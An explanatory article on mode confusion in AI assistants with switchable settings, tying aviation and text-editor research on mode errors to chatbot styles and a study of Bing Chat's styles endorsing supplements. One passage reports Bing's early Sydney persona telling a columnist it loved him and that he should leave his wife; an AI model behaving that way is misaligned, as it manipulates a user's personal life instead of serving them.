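# Mode confusion in AI assistants with switchable behavior settings

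## What a mode is, and how AI assistants implement one

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by continuing the text they receive. Many let users switch how the assistant behaves, for example by picking a style or personality, asking for more or less reasoning before an answer, or choosing whether the assistant may edit files or only discuss them. Mode confusion is a false belief about which setting is active or what it does. The term comes from research on automated machines, especially aircraft, where such beliefs have contributed to fatal crashes.

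Suppose a tenant selects an assistant style called "Strict accuracy", under which the assistant should state only what it can support and flag anything doubtful. After an hour of chatting about the lease, the deposit and a draft letter, the tenant asks how long a tenant has to object to a rent increase. The assistant answers "thirty days", with no caveat. The tenant takes the missing caveat to mean the figure is reliable and puts the letter off for three weeks. That inference was reasonable if the strict style applied to the answer, but the tenant can't tell from the answer whether it did.

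### Modes, errors and confusion

A mode is a lasting state that makes a system handle the same input differently than it would in another state. The A key, for example, types a capital letter when Caps Lock is on and a small one when it is off. A setting is the control a user or company uses to select a mode, such as a menu, a switch, or a typed instruction. Treating the setting and the mode as the same thing does little harm on a keyboard, because pressing the key changes the state. With a language model, however, the selected setting may not match the mode the model is in.

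In *A Personal History of Modeless Text Editing and Cut/Copy-Paste* (2012), the computer scientist Larry Tesler repeats a definition he first published in 1981. A mode is a state of the interface that lasts for some time, isn't tied to any single object, and has no function except "to place an interpretation on operator input". Tesler was thinking of text editors, in which the letter D could be a piece of text or the start of a delete command. The definition fits the tenant's chat fairly well, since the style is supposed to govern how the assistant treats a question. It fits less well when a mode takes away the assistant's ability to edit files, because that does more than change how input is interpreted.

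Jef Raskin, who began the Macintosh project at Apple, included the user's attention in his definition, which DePaul University's course page *Modes* quotes in full. An interface is modal with respect to a gesture, such as a keystroke or a click, when it can respond to the gesture in several ways depending on its current state and that state is not the user's "locus of attention". The tenant's assistant was in a mode all along by Tesler's definition, but by Raskin's it became modal at some point in the hour, when the tenant's attention moved from the style menu to the deposit. Modality in Raskin's sense depends on what the user is attending to at a given moment, so it can't be determined from the software alone. The disagreement is old, and the section of Raskin's book *The Humane Interface* also titled *Modes* notes that even interface professionals have differed over what counts as a mode.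 In practice the two men did not differ much. Tesler, who spent much of his career removing modes from software, accepts them in graphics programs when they support a metaphor such as picking up a brush and when the indicator is where the user is almost certain to be looking.

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the system is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, treats it as a joint breakdown of person and machine. The error requires both a user who has lost track of the current mode and a machine that responds to the same input differently depending on the mode. The tenant's three-week delay was a mode error if the strict style had lapsed.

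Mode confusion is the false belief itself, whether or not an error follows. The tenant may be confused even if thirty days happens to be correct. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004) complained in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* that the literature had used the term for years without a rigorous definition. They informally define it as a mismatch between a system's observed behavior and the user's mental model of it. They illustrate it with two small state diagrams, one for a machine and one for what its user believes about the machine. The diagrams diverge at the second input but yield the same outputs until the fourth, so in between the user is wrong and has no sign of it.

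A mode mismatch is likely to go unnoticed for longer with a language model. The machine in the diagrams gives one fixed output for each state and input, so the user eventually sees a mismatch. A language model can word the same answer in many ways within a single mode, and a confident sentence can appear under either a strict or a loose style. A user would often need to compare many answers to tell which mode produced them.

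Mode awareness, the opposite of mode confusion, is knowing which mode is active, what it does, and what will change it. Users need to know what will change the mode because some systems, such as autopilots, switch modes without the user ordering it at that moment (an "uncommanded mode change").

### Four ways to build a setting

A conversation with an assistant consists of turns, each a message from the user or a reply. At every turn, the product typically sends the model one long text. It begins with the system prompt, which is text that the company or product places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. The earlier turns come next, followed by the new message. The context window limits how much text the model can handle at once, including text it produces. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on business data tasks, 65 runs exhausted the window. All were from Qwen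 3.8 Max, which had the shortest window of the models tested, and higher reasoning effort filled it sooner.

The simplest way to build a setting is to add text to the model's input. Claude Code, a programming assistant, offers styles with names such as Concise and Explanatory. According to Anthropic's *Output styles*, each style is a set of instructions that Claude Code sends with every request. The same page says that a style is an instruction the model follows, "so nothing enforces it". Users can also write standing instructions in a file. According to Anthropic's *Modifying system prompts*, the software adds the file's contents to the conversation without changing the system prompt. These files therefore also work by adding text, and Anthropic describes them as "context, not enforced configuration".

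A setting can also swap the model. When the user picks another name from a menu, the product sends the conversation to a different network, perhaps a slow one built for hard problems instead of a quick one built for chat. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), by contrast, presents a single model with reasoning and non-reasoning modes, so that users don't have to switch between a reasoning model and a chatbot. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, adds that one model with two modes is cheaper and simpler to deploy than two models.

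A network with two modes needs a control signal, a short marker that developers train the model to obey. Qwen3's developers took a model that already reasoned at length before answering and trained it further on a mixture of examples. In some, the user's message contained the flag /think and the reply contained a block of reasoning followed by an answer, while in others the flag was /no_think and the reasoning block was empty. For longer conversations, the developers inserted both flags at random into the user's messages, and each reply followed the most recent flag.

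A developer can also switch modes without a flag. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes a procedure in which the software starts the reply with an empty reasoning block. Because the model was trained on many such blocks, it goes straight to the answer.

How well a model obeys the signal depends on its training. Qwen3's developers tested a 32-billion-parameter version on conversations with flags inserted at random. It scored 88.7 after the stage that introduced the two modes and 98.9 after a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own output. Obedience also depends on the form of the signal. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes another two-mode model, reports that explicit flags switched modes more reliably than the empty block in early experiments, so the developers dropped the block.

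The last way to implement a mode is to restrict which actions the model's text can trigger, without changing the text itself. When an assistant edits a file, the model writes a request to use a tool, and ordinary software either runs the request or refuses it. Anthropic writes that permission rules in Claude Code are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". A rule that denies a whole tool removes that tool from the model's input, while a narrower rule blocks only particular calls to the tool. Instructions in the prompt can affect which calls the model attempts, but they can't change which ones the software allows.

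A requested setting reaches the model as text, which the model may fail to follow. Styles, typed instructions and control signals are all requested settings, even when the model has been thoroughly trained to follow them. Software outside the model applies an enforced setting, such as a tool permission or the choice of model. One feature can mix the two. Qwen3 lets a user cap the length of the reasoning; at the cap, software cuts the reasoning off and inserts an instruction to answer now. The cut is enforced, but the instruction is a request that the model may not follow.

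Enforcement also has gaps, because it covers only what the rule matches. Anthropic warns that a rule against commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code, will not catch the same command written as "git -C . push". Still, software can check a command, a model's name or a word count without judging the quality of an answer, but it has no comparable check for candor, tone or truth. The tenant's strict style, like most styles and personalities, therefore almost has to be a requested setting.

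### Four questions to ask of any setting

*Designed for Use*, a handbook for interface designers, defends modes in a chapter called *Modes Are Not Always Bad*. Modes do harm, on this view, only when they are nonobvious, unexpected or hard to leave. That is a sensible standard for a text editor, in which insert mode can be relied on to insert. A requested setting needs a further test, because the model may not do what the setting asks. For AI assistants the standard becomes four questions:

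- Does the user know which setting is on?
- Does the setting's name describe what it changes?
- Does the model behave accordingly?
- Does the setting start and stop on command?

The answer to any one of these questions can be "no" when the other three answers are "yes", and each such failure could have misled the tenant.

A user may believe that the strict style is on when the default style is. A typing error can cause this in Claude Code, where users can type a style's name into a settings file. According to Anthropic's documentation, the file is case-sensitive, and "explanatory" with a lowercase "e" gives the Default style. The model then follows the default instructions throughout the conversation. Tesler's condition about indicators is relevant here because in a chat the user is looking at the newest message, and the name of the style is usually somewhere else.

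Or the tenant may know that the strict style is on but be misled by its name. The instructions behind "Strict accuracy" might tell the model to avoid speculation and keep to plain statements without telling it to look up the law, in which case the answer "Thirty days" fully complies. Real labels can be similarly imprecise. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, accepts seven names for the amount of reasoning a model should do, but the table in its *思考模式* ("Thinking mode") maps them to only three levels. "Minimal" and "low" both give low; "medium", "high" and "xhigh" all give high; "max" and "ultra" both give max. Under this mapping, switching from "medium" to "xhigh" changes nothing. According to DeepSeek's English-language *Thinking Mode*, in mid-2026 a request for "xhigh" produced the high level on one of the company's models and the max level on another. *Argo-Bench* lists similar mergers in models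 from several other companies.

These mappings are public, and they let software written for one company's labels run on another company's model. But the user sees the label and has no reason to look up the mapping. There is also no common scale to learn. Of the 15 models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), six had an adjustable reasoning effort. Two of these offered low, medium and high, three offered high and max, and one took a number on a continuous scale.

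A model may not comply with a mode even when the user has chosen the right one and its name is clear. The tenant's instruction goes out with every request, and the model still supplies an unsupported figure. The best evidence that this can happen with a mainstream switch comes from *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models stopped writing out their reasoning when thinking mode was turned off. A second model judged whether the text before each final answer contained an actual step of inference, rather than a stock phrase or a restatement of the question, and it agreed with human annotators 98.8 percent of the time. On open-ended questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out reasoning in 99.9 percent of its responses.

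That result is partly a matter of naming, because turning thinking off removes the separate reasoning block but moves the reasoning into the ordinary answer. The switch also has large effects. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B solved 63 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems with thinking on and 24 percent with it off, and that its replies were about a third as long with it off. Naming cannot explain the results Lei and colleagues got when they told five models, with thinking mode fully off, to give just the answer. Only about 40 percent of responses to open-ended questions complied, and average accuracy fell by some 15 percentage points.

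A model can follow a setting well just after the user selects it and still not follow it for the right stretch of time. The tenant's style may have worked for forty minutes and then faded while its text was still in the system prompt, a weakening known as instruction drift. A setting can also take effect late. Until version 2.1.251 of Claude Code, a user who switched styles in the middle of a session got the new one only after clearing the conversation or opening another. The new style now applies from the next message. A setting can also last too long. Tesler recalls that users of older software often asked, "How do I get out of this mode?" With a language model, the user may switch the mode off in the menu and find that the old behavior continues. This is relapse, a model's continued obedience to an instruction that the user has withdrawn.

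A label reading "Strict accuracy: on" beside each reply given in that mode would have helped the tenant in only one of these cases, the one in which the default style was on and the label would have been missing. In the others, the label would have correctly shown which mode was selected, and the tenant would have trusted the thirty-day figure even more.

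## Text editors and airline cockpits: the original research on mode error

The tenant acted sensibly on a false belief about the assistant's mode. Psychologists began studying such mistakes around 1980, in people using text editors with separate modes for entering text and giving commands.

The psychologist Donald Norman took the name "mode error" from these editors. In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), he examined about 1,000 slips, or unintended actions. He had collected 200 of them himself, and most of the mode errors among those 200 involved computers. In one experimental editor, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and could not undo the damage.

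Many slips happen while someone is carrying out a plan. Norman's examples include a driver who means to stop at the fish store but follows the usual route and arrives home without fish, and a man who picked up his ringing office phone and bellowed "Come in" at it. A mode error starts earlier, when a person misreads the situation. They then correctly carry out an action that would be reasonable in the situation they have in mind, but they are in a different one.

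This makes mode errors hard to catch, even for careful users. Norman argued that people notice a slip when they detect a discrepancy between what they expected and what happened. A typist in the wrong mode can check every keystroke against the plan and find nothing wrong, because the discrepancy is in how the editor responds. Norman later turned this into a design rule, reprinted in O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*: mode errors suggest the need for better feedback, and the system should make its state clear to the user.

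### A foot pedal and a pink screen

Norman's rule doesn't specify what kind of feedback works. *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton, 1992) compared a signal users could see with one they could feel. The study used a cut-down version of vi, an editor notorious for mode errors. In vi's navigation mode the keys h, j, k and l move the cursor, while in insert mode they type letters. The standard editor gave no sign of which mode was on.

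Twelve experienced vi users and twelve novices had to insert the string "errorerror" after every capitalized word in a text. Each block of about 190 words contained 75 such words, so participants switched modes constantly. A second computer interrupted them every three to six seconds with a beep and a digit to make them lose track. They had to click the matching button before returning to the text.

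Each participant worked under four conditions, which combined two ways of switching modes with two kinds of screen. Participants switched modes either with the keyboard, pressing "i" to start inserting and Escape to stop, or with a pedal, which they held down to insert and released to navigate. In two of the conditions the entire screen turned dark pink during insert mode, and in the other two it stayed white.

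The researchers counted a mode error when navigation letters appeared in the text or when users typed any part of "errorerror" in navigation mode. Extra presses of Escape were harder to classify because experienced users often pressed it just to make sure they were back in navigation mode, so the researchers ran the analysis with and without those presses.

Both signals reduced mode errors under either count, but the pedal reduced them more. The method of switching explained 11 to 16 percent of the variation in errors, and the pink screen explained 4 to 5 percent. Among experienced users, the pink screen reduced errors with the keyboard but gave no further benefit with the pedal. The pedal, but not the pink screen, also shortened the pause before participants resumed editing after an interruption, which the researchers took as a measure of uncertainty about the mode.

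The comparison depends partly on how strong each signal was, and Sellen and colleagues concede that a flashing screen might have worked better. Still, few products use the whole screen as a mode indicator. Experts made slightly more mode errors than novices, although the difference was not statistically significant. But the experts had an easy remedy, since pressing Escape in vi always returns the editor to a known state.

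### Why a held mode is harder to forget

The pedal might have worked only because users pressed it with a foot, which left their hands free. A second experiment tested this with fifteen experienced vi users and no pink screen. It added a latching pedal, which switched insert mode on with one press and off with another. If the benefit came from using a foot, both pedals should have worked equally well.

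The held pedal produced significantly fewer errors than the latching pedal or the keyboard. With the extra Escape presses left out, the latching pedal was no better than the keyboard. Eleven of the fifteen participants liked the held pedal best. However, participants pressed or released it a fraction of a second out of step with their typing 18 times, compared with twice for the latching pedal. The researchers counted these timing errors separately from mode errors.

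With a latch, the user has to remember the mode or look for a sign of it. With a held pedal, the user can feel the mode as continuous pressure in the leg, without looking away from the text. A user who forgets about a held mode is also likely to relax the foot and so end it, while a forgotten latched mode stays on. The Shift key is held and Caps Lock is a latch, and the researchers expect latches to cause more errors.

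The experiments don't show whether the effort of holding matters or only the sensation of pressure. Sellen and colleagues suggest testing this by having the machine apply pressure to the user's arm for as long as a mode lasts. Held modes suit brief, frequent departures from a main task, such as typing one capital letter or dragging an icon, but not a state that has to last for hours or a system with a dozen modes.

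### What pilots knew about their autopilots

An airliner's autopilot has modes that stay on until they are changed, and some of them switch without an order from the pilot. On the Boeing 737-300, the flight management system can fly a route that the pilots have typed into a computer, or hold a heading, speed or altitude that they dial in on a panel. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) used a survey, observations of training and a simulator experiment to study how well pilots understood this system.

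The survey went to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. Of these, 45 percent agreed that there were still modes and features of the system they did not understand. Among pilots with at least 1,200 hours of line flying, 67 percent disagreed with the statement, compared with 28 percent of those with fewer hours.

In 28 reports, pilots also described being surprised when the system changed mode without a command from them. This happened most often after a pilot had selected vertical speed mode, which holds a chosen rate of climb or descent. When that rate pushed the airspeed out of its target range, the system switched to a mode that protects the airspeed and lets the rate change.

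Another 38 reports concerned the logic of vertical navigation, the mode that manages climbs and descents along the route the pilots typed in. One crew leveled off at 29,000 feet, as air traffic control had asked, but left the planned 31,000 feet in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have begun its descent. By the time the pilots worked out why, the airspeed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to regain the planned path.

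Reports like these show what can go wrong but not how often, since pilots with a problem to report may have been more likely to reply. Sarter and Woods therefore also watched ten crews during fifteen training sessions. After the early sessions, the pilots had almost no trouble with basics such as data formats. Their later errors and questions were about how the system's parts worked together. Often a pilot could describe what the automatic throttle does in a normal takeoff but could not apply that knowledge to an aborted one.

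### The simulator experiment

Twenty pilots then each flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft type, averaging about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training. An instructor acted as the second pilot and as air traffic control. The researchers had built the flight around the weak points identified in the earlier studies, with a task, failure or question to test each one.

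Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern, but the pilots did much worse on the other probes.

| What the probe required | Pilots who failed |
|---|---|
| Abort a takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on | 16 of 20 left out the step of disconnecting it |
| Predict both automatic-throttle indications during takeoff | 15 of 20 |
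| Give the altitude at which go-around mode becomes available | 15 of 20 |
| Leave approach mode after the aircraft has locked on to the landing signals | 7 of 20 knew no method; 7 more included one that would not work |
| Explain how the system controls speed in two kinds of automatic descent | 11 of 20 for one kind, 12 of 20 for the other |
| Predict what happens if the climb is too steep in vertical speed mode | 11 of 20, including all 6 in training |
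| Lower the selected altitude before engaging approach mode | 8 of 20 |
| Activate a mode after entering a new target | 7 of 20 forgot at least once |
| Explain the effects of losing the glideslope, the signal that guides the final descent | 46 percent for a loss above 1,500 feet, 85 percent for one below |

A small gap in knowledge can matter in an aborted takeoff. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle drives the engines to takeoff power, so if a pilot pulls the levers back at 40 knots, they will move forward again unless he disconnects it. Above 64 knots, the levers stay where he puts them. Of the four pilots who gave the right procedure, one did so only because he thought it was standard and did not know what it prevented.

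These numbers aren't failure rates for ordinary flying, because the researchers chose situations they expected to cause trouble. Several probes were questions, and a pilot who gives an incomplete answer might still react correctly when the levers move under his hand. Two pilots said they would hold the throttles back "just in case". But the experienced pilots did worse than the survey had suggested, and some were surprised. One pilot said in the debriefing, "I never knew that I did not know this."

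Sarter and Woods explain this partly by pilots' habit of relying on a few familiar modes and switching to simpler ones when things get complicated. That works on most flights, so pilots rarely discover what they have misunderstood.

### Three causes that reinforce each other

In a later review, *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) conclude that surprises are most likely when weak feedback and faulty mental models coincide with automation that acts without an immediately preceding command.

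Feedback can be weak even when all the information is on display. When the simulated glideslope signal failed, its indicator disappeared from an instrument the pilots were looking at, but some took several minutes to notice. New indications are easy to miss too. Rosenkrans (2008) reports in *Autoflight Audit* that Boeing researchers found pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of the mode changes on the main flight display, although a green box briefly surrounds each new mode. He also cites a 1995 simulator experiment in which the researchers triggered mode changes that the pilots had not ordered. Although the display showed each change normally, 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path.

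A mental model is a person's understanding of how a system works, and it can be reasonable but wrong. In the approach-mode probe, six pilots thought they could leave the mode by pressing its button again, as they could with many everyday switches, but this button did not work that way. A pilot with that belief could watch the display closely, know exactly which mode was on, and still lose time when air traffic control ordered a sudden turn.

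Uncommanded mode changes make both problems worse, because the pilot has to follow events as well as remember his own actions. A pilot's command can also have an unintended effect. Sarter and Woods give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed at Bangalore in 1990. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude the pilot had set earlier, selecting a lower one also activated a mode that idles the engines and maintains speed by descending. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know how close he was to the earlier altitude, and so had no reason to look for a mode change.

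The causes also reinforce one another. A pilot with a faulty model looks for the wrong indication or looks at the wrong moment. He then misses the mode change and learns nothing from it, so his model stays faulty. Training can correct some of this, but Sarter and Woods also recommend reducing the number and complexity of modes. Rosenkrans reports that Boeing later presented a design with seven modes, compared with about 25 in a typical airliner. The mode labels describe what the aircraft is doing, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN".

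### The Strasbourg crash

Mode confusion can occur even when the automation hasn't changed modes on its own. On 20 January 1992 an A320 approaching Strasbourg descended far too steeply and hit Mont Sainte-Odile. According to the official accident report, in a passage quoted by Rosenkrans, the descent resulted from "an unintentional command on the part of the crew", who believed that the autopilot was in a different vertical mode from the one selected.

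The pilots are suspected of entering a descent angle while the autopilot was set to accept a descent rate. Sarter and Woods describe a cockpit in which pilots enter both through the same display. An angle of 2.5 degrees and a rate of 2,500 feet per minute look almost identical there, although pilots say them differently aloud. At 150 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses about 660 feet per minute, so a pilot who wanted the angle and got the rate would descend almost four times as fast as intended.

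The official finding supports mode confusion, but the mix-up of angle and rate is only the suspected cause. Investigators can reconstruct an aircraft's path and settings, but they have to infer what its crew believed. A crew that knew the mode and dialed in the wrong number could have produced the same descent. The look-alike display makes the suspected mistake easy to understand but doesn't prove that it happened.

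### Finding mode confusion with two diagrams

Accidents and simulator flights reveal mode confusion only after the system is built. Asaf Degani, a human-factors researcher, and John Rushby, a computer scientist, helped develop a way to look for it on paper. The method uses a pair of diagrams like Bredereke and Lankenau's, with arrows showing which input leads from one state to the next. The analyst applies the same inputs to both diagrams and looks for a point where the predicted behavior differs.

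Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, analyze an incident in which Degani was the driver. On a rainy night he set his car's cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles, by which time he had forgotten the cruise control. He took an exit that ran downhill and then up to a curve at a busy intersection, and took his foot off the gas to slow down. When the car's speed fell just below 40, the cruise control took over and drove the car forward. He lost control of the car, but the intersection happened to be empty.

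Their diagram of the cruise control has five states: off; on with no speed set; on with a speed stored but not in use, as after braking; engaged but overridden by the gas pedal; and actively holding the speed. They describe the driver's expectations in words, and a second diagram of these expectations needs only two states, one in which the cruise control governs the speed and one in which the driver does.

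| Input | Machine's state | Driver's belief | Same behavior predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver sets the speed at 40 | Actively holding 40 | Cruise control governs the speed | Yes |
| Driver presses the gas pedal and reaches 60 | Engaged but overridden | Driver governs the speed | Yes |
| Driver lifts his foot and the car slows | Engaged but overridden | Driver governs the speed | Yes |
| Speed falls to 40 | Actively holding 40 | Driver governs the speed | No: the machine holds 40, but the driver expects the car to keep slowing |

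The problem first appears in the second row, where the driver's diagram has no equivalent of "engaged but overridden". The car's behavior does not reveal this for ten miles. The last change is also the only one in the system that happens without the driver doing anything at that moment.

Five machine states and two user states can form at most ten pairs, few enough for a person to check by hand. An autopilot has far too many, so analysts use programs called model checkers to explore every combination the system can reach. A team from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins applied such methods to a simplified model of a regional jet's flight guidance system. Rosenkrans reports that even a partial analysis revealed hidden modes, pilot inputs the system ignored, and surprising ways of entering and leaving unusual modes.

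The controls in the driver's car looked the same whether the cruise control was only switched on or was engaged and overridden. Andre and Degani point out that even someone with a perfect diagram could not have told these states apart without remembering what had happened earlier. They hold that a display should make such memory unnecessary. An indicator reading "engaged at 40" would have done so.

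The method's results are only as accurate as the user's diagram, which the analyst has to obtain from manuals, interviews or observation. Pilots of the same aircraft gave different wrong answers about how to leave approach mode, so one diagram can't represent them all.

### From the cockpit to the chatbot

Much of this applies directly to AI assistants. Participants made mode errors in front of a pink screen, and pilots missed boxed indications on their main display, so the name of a style at the edge of a chat window will often go unnoticed. Absent signals are a particular problem. Pilots were slow to notice that an indicator had vanished, and the tenant had to judge the mode from the absence of a caveat. Most chatbot users also have no instructor or simulator to help them discover what they have misunderstood.

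They may also get less help from the system's behavior. Woods and Sarter note that crews usually discover a mode problem when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude where it should have leveled off. The tenant did not get even this late warning.

The greatest difference is that a cockpit mode is deterministic once engaged. In vertical speed mode, the autopilot holds the selected rate until a specific condition ends the mode. Even the mode changes that surprised pilots followed rules that a manual could state and a pilot could learn. A language model may follow a requested setting in one answer and not in the next, as in the tests by Lei and colleagues, and no training would let a user predict when.

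The two-diagram method therefore covers only part of an assistant. An analyst can diagram the states of the ordinary software, such as which style the user has selected, which instructions the product sends and which tools it allows. Such a diagram would have exposed the old delay in Claude Code's style switch. But the analyst can't draw a single arrow from "strict style selected" to "doubtful claims flagged". At most, they can measure how often the first leads to the second, and that frequency may change with the question and the length of the conversation.

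Held modes also apply only partly to AI assistants. A product could apply a style to one message at a time, so that a user who forgot about it would return to the default. Users would then be less likely to think that a style chosen an hour ago was still selected. In the vi experiment, though, holding the pedal guaranteed insert mode because the editor enforced it. Choosing "Strict accuracy" for every message would guarantee that the model received the instruction each time, but the model might still not follow it.

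## Bing Chat's Creative, Balanced and Precise styles

The tenant's "Strict accuracy" style is invented, but Microsoft offered a similar one for more than a year. It launched Bing Chat, a chatbot in its search engine, in February 2023 and soon added three styles called Creative, Balanced and Precise. Microsoft renamed the product Copilot late that year. The styles are the best-known case of a company offering accuracy as a setting, and researchers tested whether the setting worked.

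### Three descriptions of the same three styles

Bing Chat's early persona, Sydney, told a columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft is killing its AI mascot, ten months after building it* (2026). Around the beginning of March, Microsoft announced several changes at once. It had corrected behavior that made replies too constrained or made them seem "defensive or adversarial", and it introduced the three styles as "Chat Tones", which it said would let users choose the type of chat behavior that suited them.

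Two weeks later Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, gave his own account of the styles on Twitter. Search Engine Roundtable's *How Bing Thinks About The Bing Chat Modes* (2023) presented his account alongside the descriptions users saw on the Bing Chat screen.

| Style | Microsoft's announcement | Bing Chat screen | Parakhin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Shorter, more focused on search | Factual and concise, putting accuracy and relevance first | Most factual, with the least conjecture |
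| Balanced | Somewhere in between | Reasonable and coherent, balancing accuracy and creativity | Best for common tasks such as search; fastest |
| Creative | Longer and more descriptive | Original and imaginative, meant to surprise and entertain | For generating new content; longer, more expressive, slower |

The announcement describes Precise by length and searching, without mentioning accuracy, while the other two descriptions present it as the factual style. The announcement also associates search with Precise, whereas Parakhin associates it with Balanced. A tenant who wanted to look up the law on rent increases could have picked either style on Microsoft's advice.

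The on-screen description of Balanced also implies that accuracy and creativity are opposite ends of one scale, and that a user who moves toward Creative gives up some accuracy. This claim about the model's behavior could be false.

Microsoft did more than most companies to show which style was on. The interface turned purple, blue or green depending on the style, much as the vi editor turned pink in the experiment by Sellen and colleagues. Users still had to learn what each color meant, and the color showed only which style was selected.

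The styles also had little time to fade at first, because Microsoft limited each conversation to six turns. It planned to raise the limit, and put a turn counter at the bottom of every reply.

### How many people chose a style

In November 2023 Parakhin estimated that "maybe 60-70% of the people" used Balanced and about 15 percent used each of the others. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat / Microsoft Copilot Mode Usage* (2023) quotes his explanation that Balanced was "the fastest and the default".

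These rough numbers from a social media post suggest that perhaps 30 percent of users chose a style other than the default, which is evidence of some demand for a switch.

The figures don't show that most people preferred Balanced. Someone who compared all three styles and liked Balanced best counts the same as someone who kept it because they wanted a quick answer or never noticed the menu. To separate these groups, Microsoft could have made Precise the default for a random sample of users and counted how many stayed with it. Even a deliberate choice may have had little to do with style. Search Engine Roundtable had expected Creative to be more popular than Precise because of its image generation, and anyone who chose it to make pictures was choosing a tool rather than a style of answer. The figures also don't show whether people who selected Precise got more accurate answers.

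### The supplement test

Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed test in *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine*. Between July and September 2023, they asked each style the same 180 questions in Japanese, once each and with no further instructions, and collected 540 answers. They asked whether each of 30 of Japan's best-selling dietary supplements, including garlic, royal jelly and glucosamine, was effective against each of six conditions (cancer, diabetes, obesity, constipation, joint pain and hypertension).

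Two licensed physicians read evidence reports from Japan's National Institute of Health and Nutrition and rated each supplement-disease pair as effective, uncertain or ineffective. They then sorted the chatbot's answers into the same three categories, with substantial agreement between the two physicians. An answer was correct if its category matched their rating for that pair.

| | Creative | Balanced | Precise |
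|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "effective" | 53 (29.4%) | 86 (47.8%) | 81 (45.0%) |
| Answered "uncertain" | 85 (47.2%) | 54 (30.0%) | 55 (30.6%) |
| Answered "ineffective" | 42 (23.3%) | 40 (22.2%) | 44 (24.4%) |
| Correct | 65 (36.1%) | 57 (31.7%) | 57 (31.7%) |

All three styles did badly. Guessing at random among the three categories would be right a third of the time. The physicians rated only three of the 180 pairings effective: turmeric and hyaluronic acid for joint pain, and black vinegar for hypertension. They rated the other 177 uncertain or ineffective, so a chatbot that always gave the more common of those two ratings would have been right at least 89 times, far more often than any of the styles.

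The key also shows that both styles mistakenly endorsed supplements. At least 78 of the 81 supplements that Precise endorsed for a disease had no such rating from the physicians, compared with at least 50 of Creative's 53. Precise endorsed supplements about one and a half times as often as Creative, a difference of 15.6 percentage points that is unlikely to be due to chance. Almost all of the difference came from cancer, diabetes, obesity and constipation, where Precise gave 51 endorsements and Creative gave 25. The two styles gave nearly equal numbers of endorsements for joint pain and hypertension.

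Switching styles changed the answers, but someone who selected Precise to avoid unsupported health claims would have received more of them.

### How much better could Precise have been?

Creative answered eight more of the 180 questions correctly than Precise did, a gap of 4.4 percentage points, but Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy among the styles. A test of this size could still miss a real advantage for Precise.

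A 95 percent confidence interval gives a rough idea of how large that advantage could be. For two proportions p₁ and p₂, each based on n answers, it is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

Precise scored 0.317 and Creative scored 0.361, with 180 answers each, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.050. The 95% confidence interval runs from Precise being about 14 percentage points worse than Creative to about 5 points better. Balanced had the same score as Precise, and the interval for that comparison runs from about 10 points worse for Precise to about 10 points better.

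On questions like these, the data fit poorly with a large advantage for Precise over Creative, such as 15 points, but are consistent with an advantage of up to about 5 points. An advantage of that size would be useful, but most of the answers would still be wrong.

The calculation treats the answers as independent, which they were not. All three styles received the same questions, so a comparison question by question would probably give a narrower interval, but answers about the same supplement may tend to be right or wrong together, which would make it wider. Liu and colleagues also write in one passage that they opened a new chat after every question, and in another that they did so only after finishing all the questions about a supplement. If the second description is right, an early answer in favor of garlic could have influenced the next five.

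The study has other limits. The web is unusually unreliable on supplements, so a style that did poorly on that subject might do well on tax law or chemistry. All the questions were in Japanese, and the researchers asked each one only once per style, so they could not measure how much the answers varied between attempts.

At the end of September 2023, Parakhin announced "a pretty big update" to Precise that brought better answers but no new features, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft* (2023). Liu and colleagues had collected their data by then, so their results mostly or entirely describe the older version. Parakhin joked that some users had noticed the update and concluded that "Creative has gotten worse - now even Precise is better". Evidently some people had preferred Creative before. Precise kept its name after the update, so anyone who had learned from experience what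 it did now had an outdated idea of it.

### Why might Creative have been more cautious?

Liu and colleagues suggest that Creative ran at a higher temperature, a number that controls how often the software picks a less likely next word. They think this may have helped the model avoid claims that were common on the web but wrong, while Balanced and Precise kept closer to the pages they found, which were often poor. Across all the answers, 73 percent of the 3,081 citations led to sources that the researchers classed as unverified, mostly blogs and other unregulated health sites. In about a tenth of the answers, at least one cited page did not support the claim attached to it.

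The second half of this explanation fits Microsoft's description of Precise as focused on search. An answer that reproduces a web page precisely will still be wrong if the page is wrong. But the researchers did not measure how closely each style followed its sources, and they had no access to the temperature settings.

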